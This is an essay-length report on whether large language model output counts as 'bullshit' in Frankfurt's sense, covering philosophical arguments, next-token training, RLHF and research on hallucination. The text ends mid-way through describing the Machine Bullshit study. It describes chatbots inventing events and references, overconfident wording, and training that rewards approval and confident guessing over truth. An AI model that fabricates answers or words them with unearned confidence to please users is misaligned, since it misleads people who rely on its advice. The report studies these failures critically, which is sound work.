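# Are Language Models Bullshitters, and Does It Matter for Their Advice?

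## What did Frankfurt mean by bullshit, and how do language models produce their answers?

In philosophy, bullshit is a technical term for speech whose speaker is not concerned with whether it is true. The term comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, which Princeton University Press reissued as a short book in 2005. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several philosophers have applied the term to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This criticism matters for advice because people ask chatbots questions they might once have asked a doctor, a teacher or a friend, and often believe the answers because the chatbot gave them. Philosophers call learning something because someone said it learning by testimony. People who learn this way normally assume that the speaker was trying to get things right, and the critics deny that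 language models try to do this.

### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt explains bullshit by contrasting it with lying. A liar wants to lead someone away from the truth, so he has to think he knows what the truth is, and he shapes his falsehood around it. A bullshitter doesn't need to think he knows the truth. He says what suits his purpose and considers the facts only as far as they affect his chances of getting away with it.

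Suppose Anna asks a colleague when a client meeting starts, and he says "three o'clock". The meeting is at two. If he misread the calendar, he has made an honest mistake. If he knows the meeting is at two and wants Anna to be late, he is lying. If he never looked at the calendar and says "three o'clock" because he doesn't want to seem out of touch, he is bullshitting. Anna hears the same words in each case, so she can't tell from them whether he is mistaken, lying or bullshitting.

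Now suppose that the client has just rung to move the meeting to three. The bullshitter's answer is true, but it is still bullshit. The New Republic's *On Bullshit* suggests testing whether the speaker would have said the same thing had it been false. The test is rough because some liars also meet it. A salesman who knows that a jacket leaks but calls it waterproof would have said the same if it were waterproof. He is lying, because he knows the truth and wants the customer to believe the opposite. Still, the test shows why a guess can be bullshit even when it is true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still objectionable because of "how it was made". Whether someone is bullshitting therefore depends on his aims, and counting his errors cannot settle it.

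Frankfurt also distinguishes bullshit from carelessness. He retells a story from Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. After a tonsil operation, she told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he answered in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein is objecting that she is not trying to describe anything accurately, rather than accusing her of a mistake, even a careless one. Frankfurt thinks the reaction absurdly intolerant, but he takes from it what he regards as the essence of bullshit, an "indifference to how things really are".

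Bullshitters usually hide their indifference to truth. In Frankfurt's example, a politician giving a Fourth of July speech declares that the Founding Fathers acted under divine guidance. He wants his audience to think he is a patriot. He isn't trying to deceive them about American history, and he doesn't much care what they believe about it. Frankfurt says he misrepresents what he is doing by concealing that the truth of his statements is of no central interest to him. In a "bull session", by contrast, friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound. They too speak without much regard for truth, but everyone present knows it, so nobody is pretending. The later literature on chatbots distinguishes "soft bullshit", which is indifference to truth alone, from "hard bullshit", which adds an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing.

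The philosopher Kenny Easwaran (2023), in *Bullshit activities*, turns the contrast into rough definitions. An honest speaker mainly wants his hearer to believe what he says by trusting his honesty, and he believes it himself. A liar wants the same thing but believes that what he says is false. Any other speaker is bullshitting. This definition covers two rather different kinds of speaker. The Fourth of July orator isn't trying to make anyone believe in divine guidance, while the colleague who guesses the time of a meeting may very much want to be believed but has no belief about when it starts. Easwaran notes that Frankfurt wavers between a lack of concern for whether a statement is true and a lack of concern for whether the audience comes to believe it. Easwaran thinks guessers are less common than orators. For advice, though, the guesser is more troubling, because he invites trust that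 he has done nothing to earn.

Frankfurt himself conceded in 2016 that it is often unclear whether a speaker is lying or bullshitting, because it is often unclear whether he cares about the truth of what he says. In *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), the philosopher Quassim Cassam discusses Boris Johnson's claim, during the 2019 British election campaign, that his Brexit deal was "oven ready". Johnson may have believed it, half believed it or not cared, and Cassam doubts that even Johnson could have been certain which. Cassam considers defining a bullshitter instead as someone who makes claims for which he knows he lacks evidence. That is easier to check than indifference to the truth, but by this definition nearly everyone would be bullshitting much of the time.

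Frankfurt holds that bullshit can be produced with great care, and points to advertisers and political consultants who use market research and opinion polls to get every word right. In his review, Cassam also objects that an advertiser who leaves out a product's poor safety record cares about the facts enough to hide them. The objection seems fair for that advertiser, but it doesn't apply to a copywriter who tests ten slogans and keeps the one that sells best without ever asking whether it is true. Critics of language models have this kind of copywriter in mind when they point to systems that people have tuned to please.

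Frankfurt concluded that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are, because a liar keeps track of the facts while a bullshitter may lose the habit. Cassam finds this hard to believe, given the example of Goebbels. The case against chatbots doesn't depend on this ranking, because a source can be a poor one to rely on without being worse than a liar.

### Does bullshit lie in the speaker or in the text?

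In *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a rival to Frankfurt's account. He observed that the Oxford English Dictionary gives two senses of the noun. One is trivial or insincere talk, which depends on the speaker's state of mind. The other is nonsense or rubbish, which anyone can produce in any frame of mind. Frankfurt had analysed something close to insincere talk and written as if nothing else were worth analysing. Cohen was interested in rubbish, especially the sort he found in academic books.

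Cohen was most concerned with bullshit that has what he calls unclarifiable unclarity, meaning that a passage is so obscure that any clear version of it is no longer recognisable as what the author said. He borrows a test from a colleague, Arthur J. Brown. If adding or removing a "not" makes a sentence neither more nor less plausible, the reader has grasped nothing in it. Cohen considers the test sufficient to identify this kind of unclarity, but does not offer it as a definition. He also accepts that texts can be bullshit in other ways, for instance when their arguments are grossly illogical or ignore evidence.

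Frankfurt's and Cohen's definitions classify some statements differently. A student who repeats a master's impenetrable doctrine and sincerely believes it produces bullshit in Cohen's sense but not in Frankfurt's. Anna's colleague, who guesses "three o'clock", produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, but because the answer is clear, Cohen would not call it bullshit if it happened to be true. Cohen also argues that critics should target what was said rather than the process that produced it, because they cannot see the process.

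Frankfurt replied to Cohen in what is now a postscript to the anniversary edition of the book. According to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), he complained that Cohen never says what "clear" means. He also asked how unclear a text must be to qualify as bullshit, and how anyone could tell that it is unclarifiable by nature and not just new and difficult, in which case later scholars might make sense of it. Cassam's review reports that Frankfurt accepted that Cohen's kind of bullshit exists but thought it much less important and less dangerous, since few people read unintelligible books. Frankfurt also conceded that his own subject was only one kind among several. McLemee (2005), in *A Critique of Pure BS*, quotes him as not doubting Cohen's claim that it was "just one flower in the lush garden of bullshit", and as objecting only, as a joke, that bullshit is an animal product and not a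 plant.

Frankfurt and Cohen were largely describing different things, as Cohen says, but the choice between their definitions still matters a good deal for chatbots. Most of what a chatbot writes is clear. If you inserted a "not" into its sentence about the safe dose of a painkiller, any reader would react differently. Such text is not bullshit by Cohen's main criterion, and a reader can tell whether a given paragraph belongs in his wider category of rubbish by examining it. On Frankfurt's account, every sentence a chatbot produces can be bullshit, including the true ones, but anyone who claims this has to establish something about the source. Easwaran gives a sensible reason to keep the word for Frankfurt's idea, because we already have "nonsense" for defective text, and it is useful to have a term that, like "lie", refers to the state of mind behind a statement. Critics of language models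 use the word in Frankfurt's sense, and the rest of this report uses it only in that sense.

### How a language model produces an answer

Knowing how a language model produces its answers helps in judging whether it is indifferent to truth. Software first cuts the text given to the model into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From these, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The philosopher Ethan Landes (2025) gives an example with illustrative figures in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*. Given "I knocked my pencil off of my", a model might assign 50 per cent to "desk", 10 per cent to "table", 5 per cent to "notebook" and almost nothing to "ran" or "legislate".

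A separate step then picks one token. Usually the software draws at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Its operators can adjust the odds with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, "desk" is five times as likely as "table". At 0.5 it is twenty-five times as likely, and close to zero the software almost always picks "desk". The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model calculates a new set of probabilities for the next one. Landes describes this as a new run "from scratch" for each word. This is a slight overstatement, because in practice the software stores its intermediate results for the earlier text and reuses them.

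The probabilities come from training. In the first and longest stage, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and outputs probabilities for the next token at each point. It then receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With the figures above, the penalty is about 0.7 if the writer put "desk" and about 3.0 if the writer put "notebook". An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or even trillions of numbers inside it, to make such penalties smaller. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the training text is true or false. Facts still affect the probabilities, because where most writers agree that the capital of Canada is Ottawa, a model gets smaller penalties by giving "Ottawa" a high probability.

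A model fresh from this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If someone asks it for the capital of Canada, it may well continue with more quiz questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, and then on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, which is not always the true one. Developers train a second program to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second program scores highly. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

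Developers of the leading models now also train heavily on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematical problems with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model produces many attempts, often with long written working before the final answer, and training makes the kinds of attempt that pass more probable. This training rewards correctness directly, but it has no obvious counterpart for questions such as whether to forgive a brother or how to vote.

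Finally, many chatbots have tools. The model outputs a search query, other software runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, and the model's next tokens then depend on those results as well as on its training. Models can use a calculator or run code in the same way. If a railway company changes its timetable this morning, a chatbot with a search tool can give the new time this afternoon, even though it wasn't in the training text.

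Landes leaves out these later stages. He says that a model only predicts the next token, chooses one of the likelier ones, and repeats this. That is a fair account of the first stage. After the later training, however, a token's probability reflects which answers raters liked and which passed the checks, as well as how often writers have continued similar text that way.

Another limitation of the phrase "it only predicts the next word" is that it describes a model's output step but not the computation that leads to it. Given the text "37 × 48 =", a program might assign a high probability to 1776 because it has stored that line from a webpage or because it carries out the multiplication, and the phrase is true in both cases. Which description fits a given language model on a given subject has to be settled by evidence, and the phrase alone supports neither a dismissive nor an admiring view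 of the model.

The industry usually calls a model's false or invented statements "hallucinations". Landes objects that the word suggests a breakdown in something that normally works, when in his view a model is operating as designed whether its answer is right or wrong. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make a similar complaint in the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, and propose calling both the falsehoods and the activity as a whole "bullshit". They are right that no separate mechanism produces the mistakes. But something inside the model may still differ between a case where it has good grounds for "Ottawa" and a case where it is filling a gap, just as a witness may use the same voice for what she saw and what she made up.

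### Three questions to keep apart

Landes moves quickly from how a model works to the conclusion that it does not care about giving the right answer, because "There's nothing there to do the caring." At least three questions are involved, so this conclusion does not settle what the answers are worth, although critics and defenders of chatbots often argue as if it did.

One question is whether the label "bullshit" is correct. That depends on whether a language model is the kind of thing that can be indifferent to truth, and on whether the model or the company that sells it pretends otherwise. A second question is whether the output is informative, meaning that it varies with the facts closely enough for someone to learn from it. A pocket calculator gets sums right without any concern for truth, and a sincere friend may still be useless about dates if he has a bad memory. A third question is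 whether a listener may rely on an answer, which depends partly on how good the source is and partly on what she does with the answer. She may defer, believing it largely because the chatbot gave it, or she may judge the reasons it offers for herself. She may also be able to check it against another source, such as a calendar.

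## Why do some philosophers call chatbot output bullshit, and what do their critics reply?

People began calling chatbots bullshitters within days of ChatGPT's release. In early December 2022 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a post titled *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator. But it can still be amazingly useful*. The management scholar Ethan Mollick made the same charge that month in the Harvard Business Review. The philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, quotes his example: if you ask ChatGPT how we know that dinosaurs had a civilisation, it will make up a whole set of facts to explain it. In 2023 Jürgen Rudolph and colleagues put the word into the title of a paper on university assessment, *ChatGPT: Bullshit spewer or the end of traditional assessments in higher education?*

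Only some of the early writers who called chatbot output bullshit argued for the charge. In *Output first*, a philosophy talk, Jeremy Wyatt traces the recent debate to *ChatGPT is bullshit*, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater published in June 2024. Most later critics respond to their argument.

At a Harvard panel in April 2026, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz called chatbots "the ultimate bullshitters", according to Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring*. Her reasons were that chatbots don't care about anything, don't track truth and will say whatever people prefer. These are separate claims, and a source that cares about nothing could still be accurate. On the same panel, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain said that chatbots had become much more accurate since 2022, especially in medical diagnosis. If he is right, that counts against the claim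 that they don't track truth, though they may still not care about it.

### The argument in steps

Hicks, Humphries and Slater don't number their premises, but their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers design a chatbot to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it, and not to produce true statements.
2. A liar says what he believes to be false, and someone who hallucinates seems to perceive what isn't there. A chatbot that produces a falsehood does neither, so "lying" and "hallucinating" are the wrong words.
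3. Anything a speaker says with indifference to its truth is bullshit, whether or not the speaker means to mislead anyone.
4. If a chatbot has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them.
5. If a chatbot does have intentions, they follow its design, so it aims to be convincing and is again indifferent to truth.
6. A chatbot's output is therefore at least soft bullshit.
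7. It is hard bullshit as well if the designers' purposes, or the system's own function, amount to an intention to mislead people about what the system is doing.

They are confident of everything up to the sixth step and tentative about the last. The argument for soft bullshit doesn't depend on whether a language model has a mind, because the fourth and fifth steps cover both possibilities. A critic who shows that developers do design chatbots to be accurate has therefore answered only the fifth step. The fourth would be unaffected, because it relies on the absence of intentions, not on the design.

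### What do developers design a chatbot to do?

The claim about design rests on the first stage of training, next-word prediction. Hicks and colleagues accept that this training may make a chatbot more accurate than chance, since people write more truths than chance would produce. But they point out that a human bullshitter also says many true things, because doing so helps make him convincing.

They also expected little from connecting chatbots to other software. A chatbot composes a search query the same way it composes any other text, so it may send the wrong query or misreport the results. They cited tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT got only moderately better at simple mathematical questions when it could use Wolfram Alpha, a program that does calculations.

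Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, describe the design differently, listing factual accuracy among the aims of the later training on human feedback, along with fluent language and the avoidance of harmful content. When ChatGPT gives a wrong answer, they think it probably failed to learn the patterns its developers wanted. According to Wyatt, the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan argue in a 2025 reply to the Glasgow paper that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

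In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Andrew Routledge (2025), a political theorist at Liverpool, compares a chatbot to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps a walker find north because the field lines up roughly with geographic north. Similarly, he notes, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training text and the fine-tuning.

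His 2025 journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, draws on philosophical theories of what artefacts are for. In Larry Wright's theory, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tie an artefact's function to the plan for using it that its designers work out and pass on to users. Both theories make it hard to maintain that a chatbot's only function is to sound human, because developers test new models on factual questions before release and sell them to people who want to look things up.

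The compass comparison works well against the view that indirect truth-tracking is worthless, but less clearly against Hicks and colleagues. They already grant that ChatGPT may track truth "indirectly, and incidentally", and a compass tracks north without caring about it. They could also say that a company may want accuracy only because customers pay for it, much as an advertiser may stick to true claims only for fear of a fine, and that neither motive is a concern for truth.

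Still, this reply changes the claim. The first step was that developers don't design chatbots to produce true statements, which is no longer a fair description of the leading models. In 2024 the three philosophers mentioned that OpenAI planned to train models in step-by-step reasoning, but they called this resource-intensive and doubted that it would completely solve the problem. Developers now train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers. The old description may still be close to the truth for questions without such answers, because the reward there depends much more on what people like.

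### Are "lying" and "hallucinating" the wrong words?

Hicks and colleagues use the traditional definition of lying, under which a chatbot without beliefs can't lie. Whether chatbots have beliefs is disputed, but if they do, a false answer would be a lie only if it contradicted those beliefs.

The Glasgow philosophers object to "hallucination" partly because people who hallucinate have an abnormal perceptual experience, whereas a language model doesn't perceive anything. Like Landes, they also complain that the word suggests a breakdown. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) had already made that point about ChatGPT's claim that 2.5 billion people live on Mars. And as the journalist Benj Edwards observed, the word lets a company blame the model for faults in its product. Edwards prefers "confabulation", the psychologists' term for sincerely filling a gap in one's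 memory with something invented. The Glasgow philosophers reject that too, because it implies that a chatbot is remembering things when it gets them right.

They also think the wrong word leads people to try the wrong remedy. If a chatbot were misperceiving the world, giving it better sources would make sense, but they wrote that attempts to do this had failed. That claim was too strong even in 2024, since by their own account the results were mixed. It is harder to defend now that a chatbot can look up a timetable that changed this morning.

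Pantsar and Fabry would drop "bullshit" along with the other two words. They treat all three as metaphors that use the human mind to explain a machine, and say such a metaphor can fail in three ways. The two things compared may be too different, as in "snakes are just big worms". There may be no workable way to match their parts, as in "mathematics is poetry". Or the thing used to explain the other may itself be obscure, as in "life is hell". Pantsar and Fabry ask what we would lose if we simply talked about mistakes.

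This is a reasonable question for people who use "bullshit" loosely. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater define soft bullshit and argue that chatbot output literally meets the definition, so critics need to answer that argument more than judge a metaphor. The word "hallucination" may also do less harm than they fear. OpenAI researchers, whom Wyatt quotes, use it for cases where a model confidently gives an answer that isn't true, which implies nothing about perception. The same researchers blame training and testing that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If they are right, "bullshit" is to that extent the more informative word, because a chatbot that invents a reference is much more like Anna's colleague, who guessed "three o'clock", than like someone who sees things.

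### Is indifference enough?

Frankfurt sometimes writes as if a bullshitter must be hiding what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues drop this requirement, partly because several of Frankfurt's own examples don't meet it. Fania Pascal surely wasn't trying to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew about injured dogs, and it is implausible that the advertisers who associated Marlboro cigarettes with brave cowboys were pretending to believe that smokers are brave. Hicks and colleagues therefore treat hard and soft bullshit as two varieties of one kind. In the recorded explanation *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries says that hard bullshit is closer to what Frankfurt says "in at least some moods".

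Routledge thinks that dropping the requirement of a motive removes the point of the concept. He reads Frankfurt as making a moral argument that bullshit threatens respect for truth because the bullshitter pursues an ulterior motive without regard to what is true. Without the motive, he argues, we would have to include an actor rehearsing a script and a singer performing a lyric, who are indifferent to the truth of the words but aren't bullshitting.

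The actor and the singer are easy to exclude, though, because neither is asserting anything, and Wyatt suggests that the Glasgow definition presumably covers only assertions. Someone who guesses at the time of a meeting does assert something, and he seems to be bullshitting even if he only wants to end the conversation. But if the definition is restricted to assertions, it applies to chatbots only if they make assertions, and many philosophers think a speaker needs intentions to do that.

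### Can something without a mind be indifferent?

Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, yet it would be absurd to call it a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text, looks as if it is performing speech acts independently of its users and designers, and has a design that makes its text convincing. This explains why we compare chatbots, but not rocks, with speakers. But it doesn't show that a chatbot has the particular failing of a human bullshitter. According to Wyatt, Gunkel and Coghlan object that a human bullshitter can care whether his statements are true, while it is highly contentious whether a language model can.

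Fisher is willing to grant that lacking an attitude to truth counts as indifference, but she questions whether chatbots say anything at all. On the standard view, a person says something only if she has the right kind of intention. The wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" don't greet anyone. If a chatbot has no intentions, then by the same standard it doesn't say anything, so it can't say anything with indifference. This is a serious problem for the fourth step, because the lack of intentions that was meant to guarantee indifference also means that the chatbot isn't a speaker.

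Hicks, Humphries and Slater offer the partial reply that even if nobody means anything by a chatbot's sentences, we can still talk about the sentences as expressing claims. Users treat them that way. Someone who asks for the capital of France and gets "Paris" takes this as an answer.

Fisher uses the same fact to repair the argument. She defines "mindless bullshitting" without referring to attitudes, such as what a system cares about. A system bullshits when it answers a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true or false. Plain next-word prediction has no checking procedure to constrain its output, so she agrees that language models bullshit by default.

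But a developer could make a chatbot compare its draft answer with published sources before the user sees it, then remove or flag whatever doesn't match. The chatbot could also pass a calculation to Wolfram Alpha, or retrieve a statement from a document instead of generating one. Fisher thinks a chatbot isn't bullshitting when it does these things.

Her own example shows how hard this is to judge from outside. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, though she had no reason to think he ever had. It produced a detailed story about a garden party in the summer of 1992, with laughing onlookers and a soaked but good-humoured Major. When she asked again in November, it replied that there was no documented incident of this kind. It looked to her as though ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she adds in a note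 that it probably had not, since other users were still getting false stories from similar questions.

Fisher's definition is an improvement because it applies to a machine without assuming anything about its mind. It also makes the charge depend on how a particular system works, so the charge can be true of some answers but not others. Its weak point is the word "assessed". When a chatbot finds a web page and paraphrases it, the model still generates the paraphrase token by token and may get the page wrong. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would say that it is using the source to make its reply more convincing. Fisher would say that this still counts as a check, even if it is imperfect. I don't see how the definition alone could settle this, and many of the answers people now get from chatbots are paraphrases of this kind.

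Passing Fisher's test also doesn't make an answer good. She says that a checked answer may be false and that its sources may be poor. She imagines a system that checks all its answers and releases only the false ones, which would be closer to lying than to bullshitting. Her test also covers only factual questions, such as those about matters of public record. If someone asks a chatbot whether to forgive their brother, software has no reference text to check the reply against, so Fisher's definition can't settle whether the reply is bullshit.

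### Is everything a chatbot writes bullshit?

According to the Glasgow argument, a chatbot's output is always bullshit. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in which Hicks and his co-authors restate their case for general readers, says that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things". Gunkel and Coghlan accept that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit, but they would apply the term only to output with faults such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic or empty profundity.

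Wyatt illustrates the difference with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth, and none of the five it lists exists. In the other, he gives Claude a draft paper and asks for a tough referee's report, which identifies real flaws in his arguments that he had missed. We would naturally call the list bullshit and the report helpful, but on the Glasgow account both are bullshit.

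This needn't be a problem for Frankfurt's defenders, since on his account a true statement can be bullshit. Wyatt himself says that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons aren't decisive, and that a more sophisticated account of the process might be selective too. Fisher's account is arguably selective in this way.

Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This gives the results he wants for the list and the report, but it also seems to count honest mistakes as bullshit. If Anna's colleague misreads his calendar and tells her the wrong time, his answer doesn't help her find out when the meeting starts, so Wyatt would have to call it bullshit. We would then lose the distinction between getting something wrong through carelessness or bad luck and not caring whether it's true, which is what made Frankfurt's concept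 useful.

The selective accounts are right that a person seeking advice needs to tell one answer from another. Wyatt describes a model trained only on medical articles and trained always to answer. If someone asks it when Sally Hemings, an enslaved woman in Thomas Jefferson's household, was born, it will tend to produce bullshit. A model trained on plenty of early American history, and trained to answer only when it has the information, will not. Calling both models bullshitters doesn't help anyone choose between them.

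### Does anyone mean to mislead?

Chatbot output is hard bullshit only if someone intends to mislead. Undark attributed that intention to the designers. On that view, an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade people without taking care over truth or consistency. Hicks and colleagues consider this way of attributing the intention and two others.

One argument for calling chatbot output bullshit depends on the user's intentions. A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay doesn't care whether it is accurate, but wants the marker to think that an interested and attentive person wrote it. On this view, the student is a bullshitter and ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine". The argument is convincing for cases like this, but it has little to do with advice, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a pension isn't trying to pass the answer off as their own.

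The remaining argument is that the system itself may intend to mislead. Training keeps the changes that make output more convincing, much as selective breeding keeps desirable traits, and some philosophers hold that selection can give a thing purposes. The three also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They think we will make bad predictions if we treat ChatGPT as wanting to convey truths, and better ones if we treat it as wanting to seem like a normal person in conversation. If that counts as an intention, it is an intention to mislead people about what ChatGPT is.

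They admit that this depends on controversial views about minds and meaning. The argument also faces a more ordinary difficulty, because chatbots now routinely identify themselves as AI systems and companies warn that chatbots make mistakes. A user who knows both isn't under the illusion that the argument describes. A chatbot's confident and sympathetic manner might still mislead her into thinking that something has taken care over her question. But to show that the designers intend this, a critic would need evidence about particular companies, and the way language models work doesn't provide it. Routledge denies that chatbots have any truth-threatening motive of their own. He accepts that they have biases, some of which reflect their owners' politics, but points out that a biased source need not be indifferent to truth.

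### Does the word do harm?

Times Higher Education's *Blind faith tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* reports that Hicks hoped the word "bullshit" might dissuade students from using an untrustworthy technology. Routledge thinks the word is counterproductive because it encourages universities to ban chatbots or design assessments around them, when they would do better to teach students how the systems work and how to question their output. He cites a 2025 survey in which 88 per cent of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. In another study, researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written coursework, and markers failed to detect 94 per cent of it.

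These figures are good evidence that a ban would be hard to enforce, but they don't show how calling the output bullshit affects students. It isn't obvious that the word gets in the way of the teaching Routledge favours, since a student who thinks a chatbot is indifferent to truth has a reason to check its references. Routledge is more persuasive when he asks for terms for particular faults, such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations and "botlicking" for flattery. Students would learn more about what to look for from either term than from a word that covers every answer. Even if "bullshit" is less helpful to students, it could still be an accurate description of chatbot output.

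### From "bullshit" to "worthless"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that everything a chatbot produces is at least soft bullshit, and they conclude that we should be wary of relying on any of it. Even if they are right, to show that a chatbot's advice is worthless we would need another premise, that advice is worth something only if its source cares whether it is true.

The premise that a speaker who doesn't care about the truth will say things unconnected to it is roughly right about people. A colleague who cares about giving Anna the right time for a meeting will look at his calendar, so his answer will change if the meeting moves. If he doesn't care, he probably won't look, and his answer won't depend on when the meeting is. A chatbot's answer might depend on the meeting time even if the chatbot doesn't care, because its training may have rewarded correct answers or it may have a search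 tool that finds the calendar.

Even an answer with no such connection can contain something a listener can judge for herself. Suppose a chatbot advises Anna against signing a lease and says that clause nine makes her liable for roof repairs. She can read clause nine, and if it does make her liable, she has a reason to hesitate that doesn't depend on the chatbot's attitude to truth, or on whether it has one.

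To rule out both possibilities, the missing premise must therefore have two parts. The first is that the answers of a source unconcerned with truth won't vary with the facts closely enough for anyone to learn from them. The second is that a listener can get nothing from an answer except the source's assurance that it is true.

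## Does training reward models for truth or for approval?

Whether a chatbot's answers vary with the facts depends largely on what its developers reward at each stage of training. Hicks, Humphries and Slater focused on the first stage, next-word prediction, but some later critics blame the human ratings that follow.

### Why learning from text produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that chatbots would make errors even if every sentence in their training text were true. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If the training text doesn't contain a person's birthday, a model can't work it out from other facts about them.

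Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's error rate in writing claims is at least about twice its error rate in the easier task of sorting true claims from false ones. For birthdays, the sorting test uses a set of claims, half of them true and half with a wrong date picked at random. A claim is sorted as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. The exact bound subtracts two corrections from the doubled sorting error. One is roughly the ratio of right to wrong answers, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The other measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at the cut-off, and ordinary first-stage training keeps this small.

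If a date never appears in the training text, the model can only guess when sorting true claims about it from false ones. It gets half the claims wrong, so the lower bound on its error rate in writing is close to 100 per cent. This result is common sense when a model has no information about the date, but the proof also covers models that have partial information or are badly suited to a task.

To estimate how many such facts a model will lack, the paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. Turing's method estimates that the next bird has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a species she hasn't yet seen. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model that has just finished this stage to get at least 20 per cent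 of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many writers mention it.

Errors are still avoidable in a finished chatbot. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list, used a calculator for arithmetic and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never invent a birthday, but it would imitate human writing very poorly. The first stage of training rewards imitation, so developers who want a model to admit ignorance reliably have to train it to do so later.

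### Does approval leave any room for truth?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that training on human ratings, or RLHF, rewards approval rather than truth. On DeVilling's account, raters choose answers that are helpful, thorough and polished, and mark down answers that admit uncertainty. The result is "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model's parameters, so his claim is that RLHF never pushes a model towards an answer because it is true. Despite his title, DeVilling thinks RLHF makes chatbots indifferent to truth, in Frankfurt's sense, rather than liars. He thinks their courteous manner hides this indifference.

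In one of his examples, an exchange from October 2024, a user asked a commercial chatbot for the time in Tokyo. The chatbot replied that it was 3:47 p.m. When the user pointed out that it had no access to live information, it apologised and said that it should not have given a time.

The claim that truth has no effect on RLHF can't be right in general. Suppose a rater compares two equally fluent answers about the capital of Canada, one giving Ottawa and the other Toronto. If she knows the answer or looks it up, she will probably choose Ottawa, and training on her choice will make the true answer more probable. The claim would hold only if raters never recognised true answers or never preferred them. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which RLHF reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

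DeVilling's evidence is also weaker than his claim. He cites a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, in which evaluators rated a chatbot's answers to medical questions above doctors' answers for both quality and empathy. DeVilling infers that the evaluators were rewarding presentation, but the study didn't assess accuracy separately, so its results can't show that they ignored accuracy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the more modest claim that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model trained to predict their choices inherits this preference. This could be true even if raters also reward accuracy whenever they can recognise it.

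DeVilling is more convincing about answers that raters can't check. A rater with a few minutes to assess answers on an obscure point of tenancy law may well prefer a confident answer to a cautious one, whether or not the confident one is true. RLHF would then reward truth where raters can recognise it and confidence where they can't. This is worrying for advice, because people often ask for it when they can't judge the matter themselves.

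DeVilling also points out that a model's probabilities can be well calibrated while its wording is overconfident. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers, and 35 of them are right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", the user can't tell that 30 per cent are wrong. DeVilling thinks developers should reward language whose confidence matches the evidence, although he admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure the evidence for an arbitrary sentence.

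### What happened when developers rewarded satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested the effect of RLHF directly. In its scenarios, a customer in an imaginary online shop chooses among three products and sees only their prices, while an AI assistant also has information about their features. The customer might ask which television has an OLED screen. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it.

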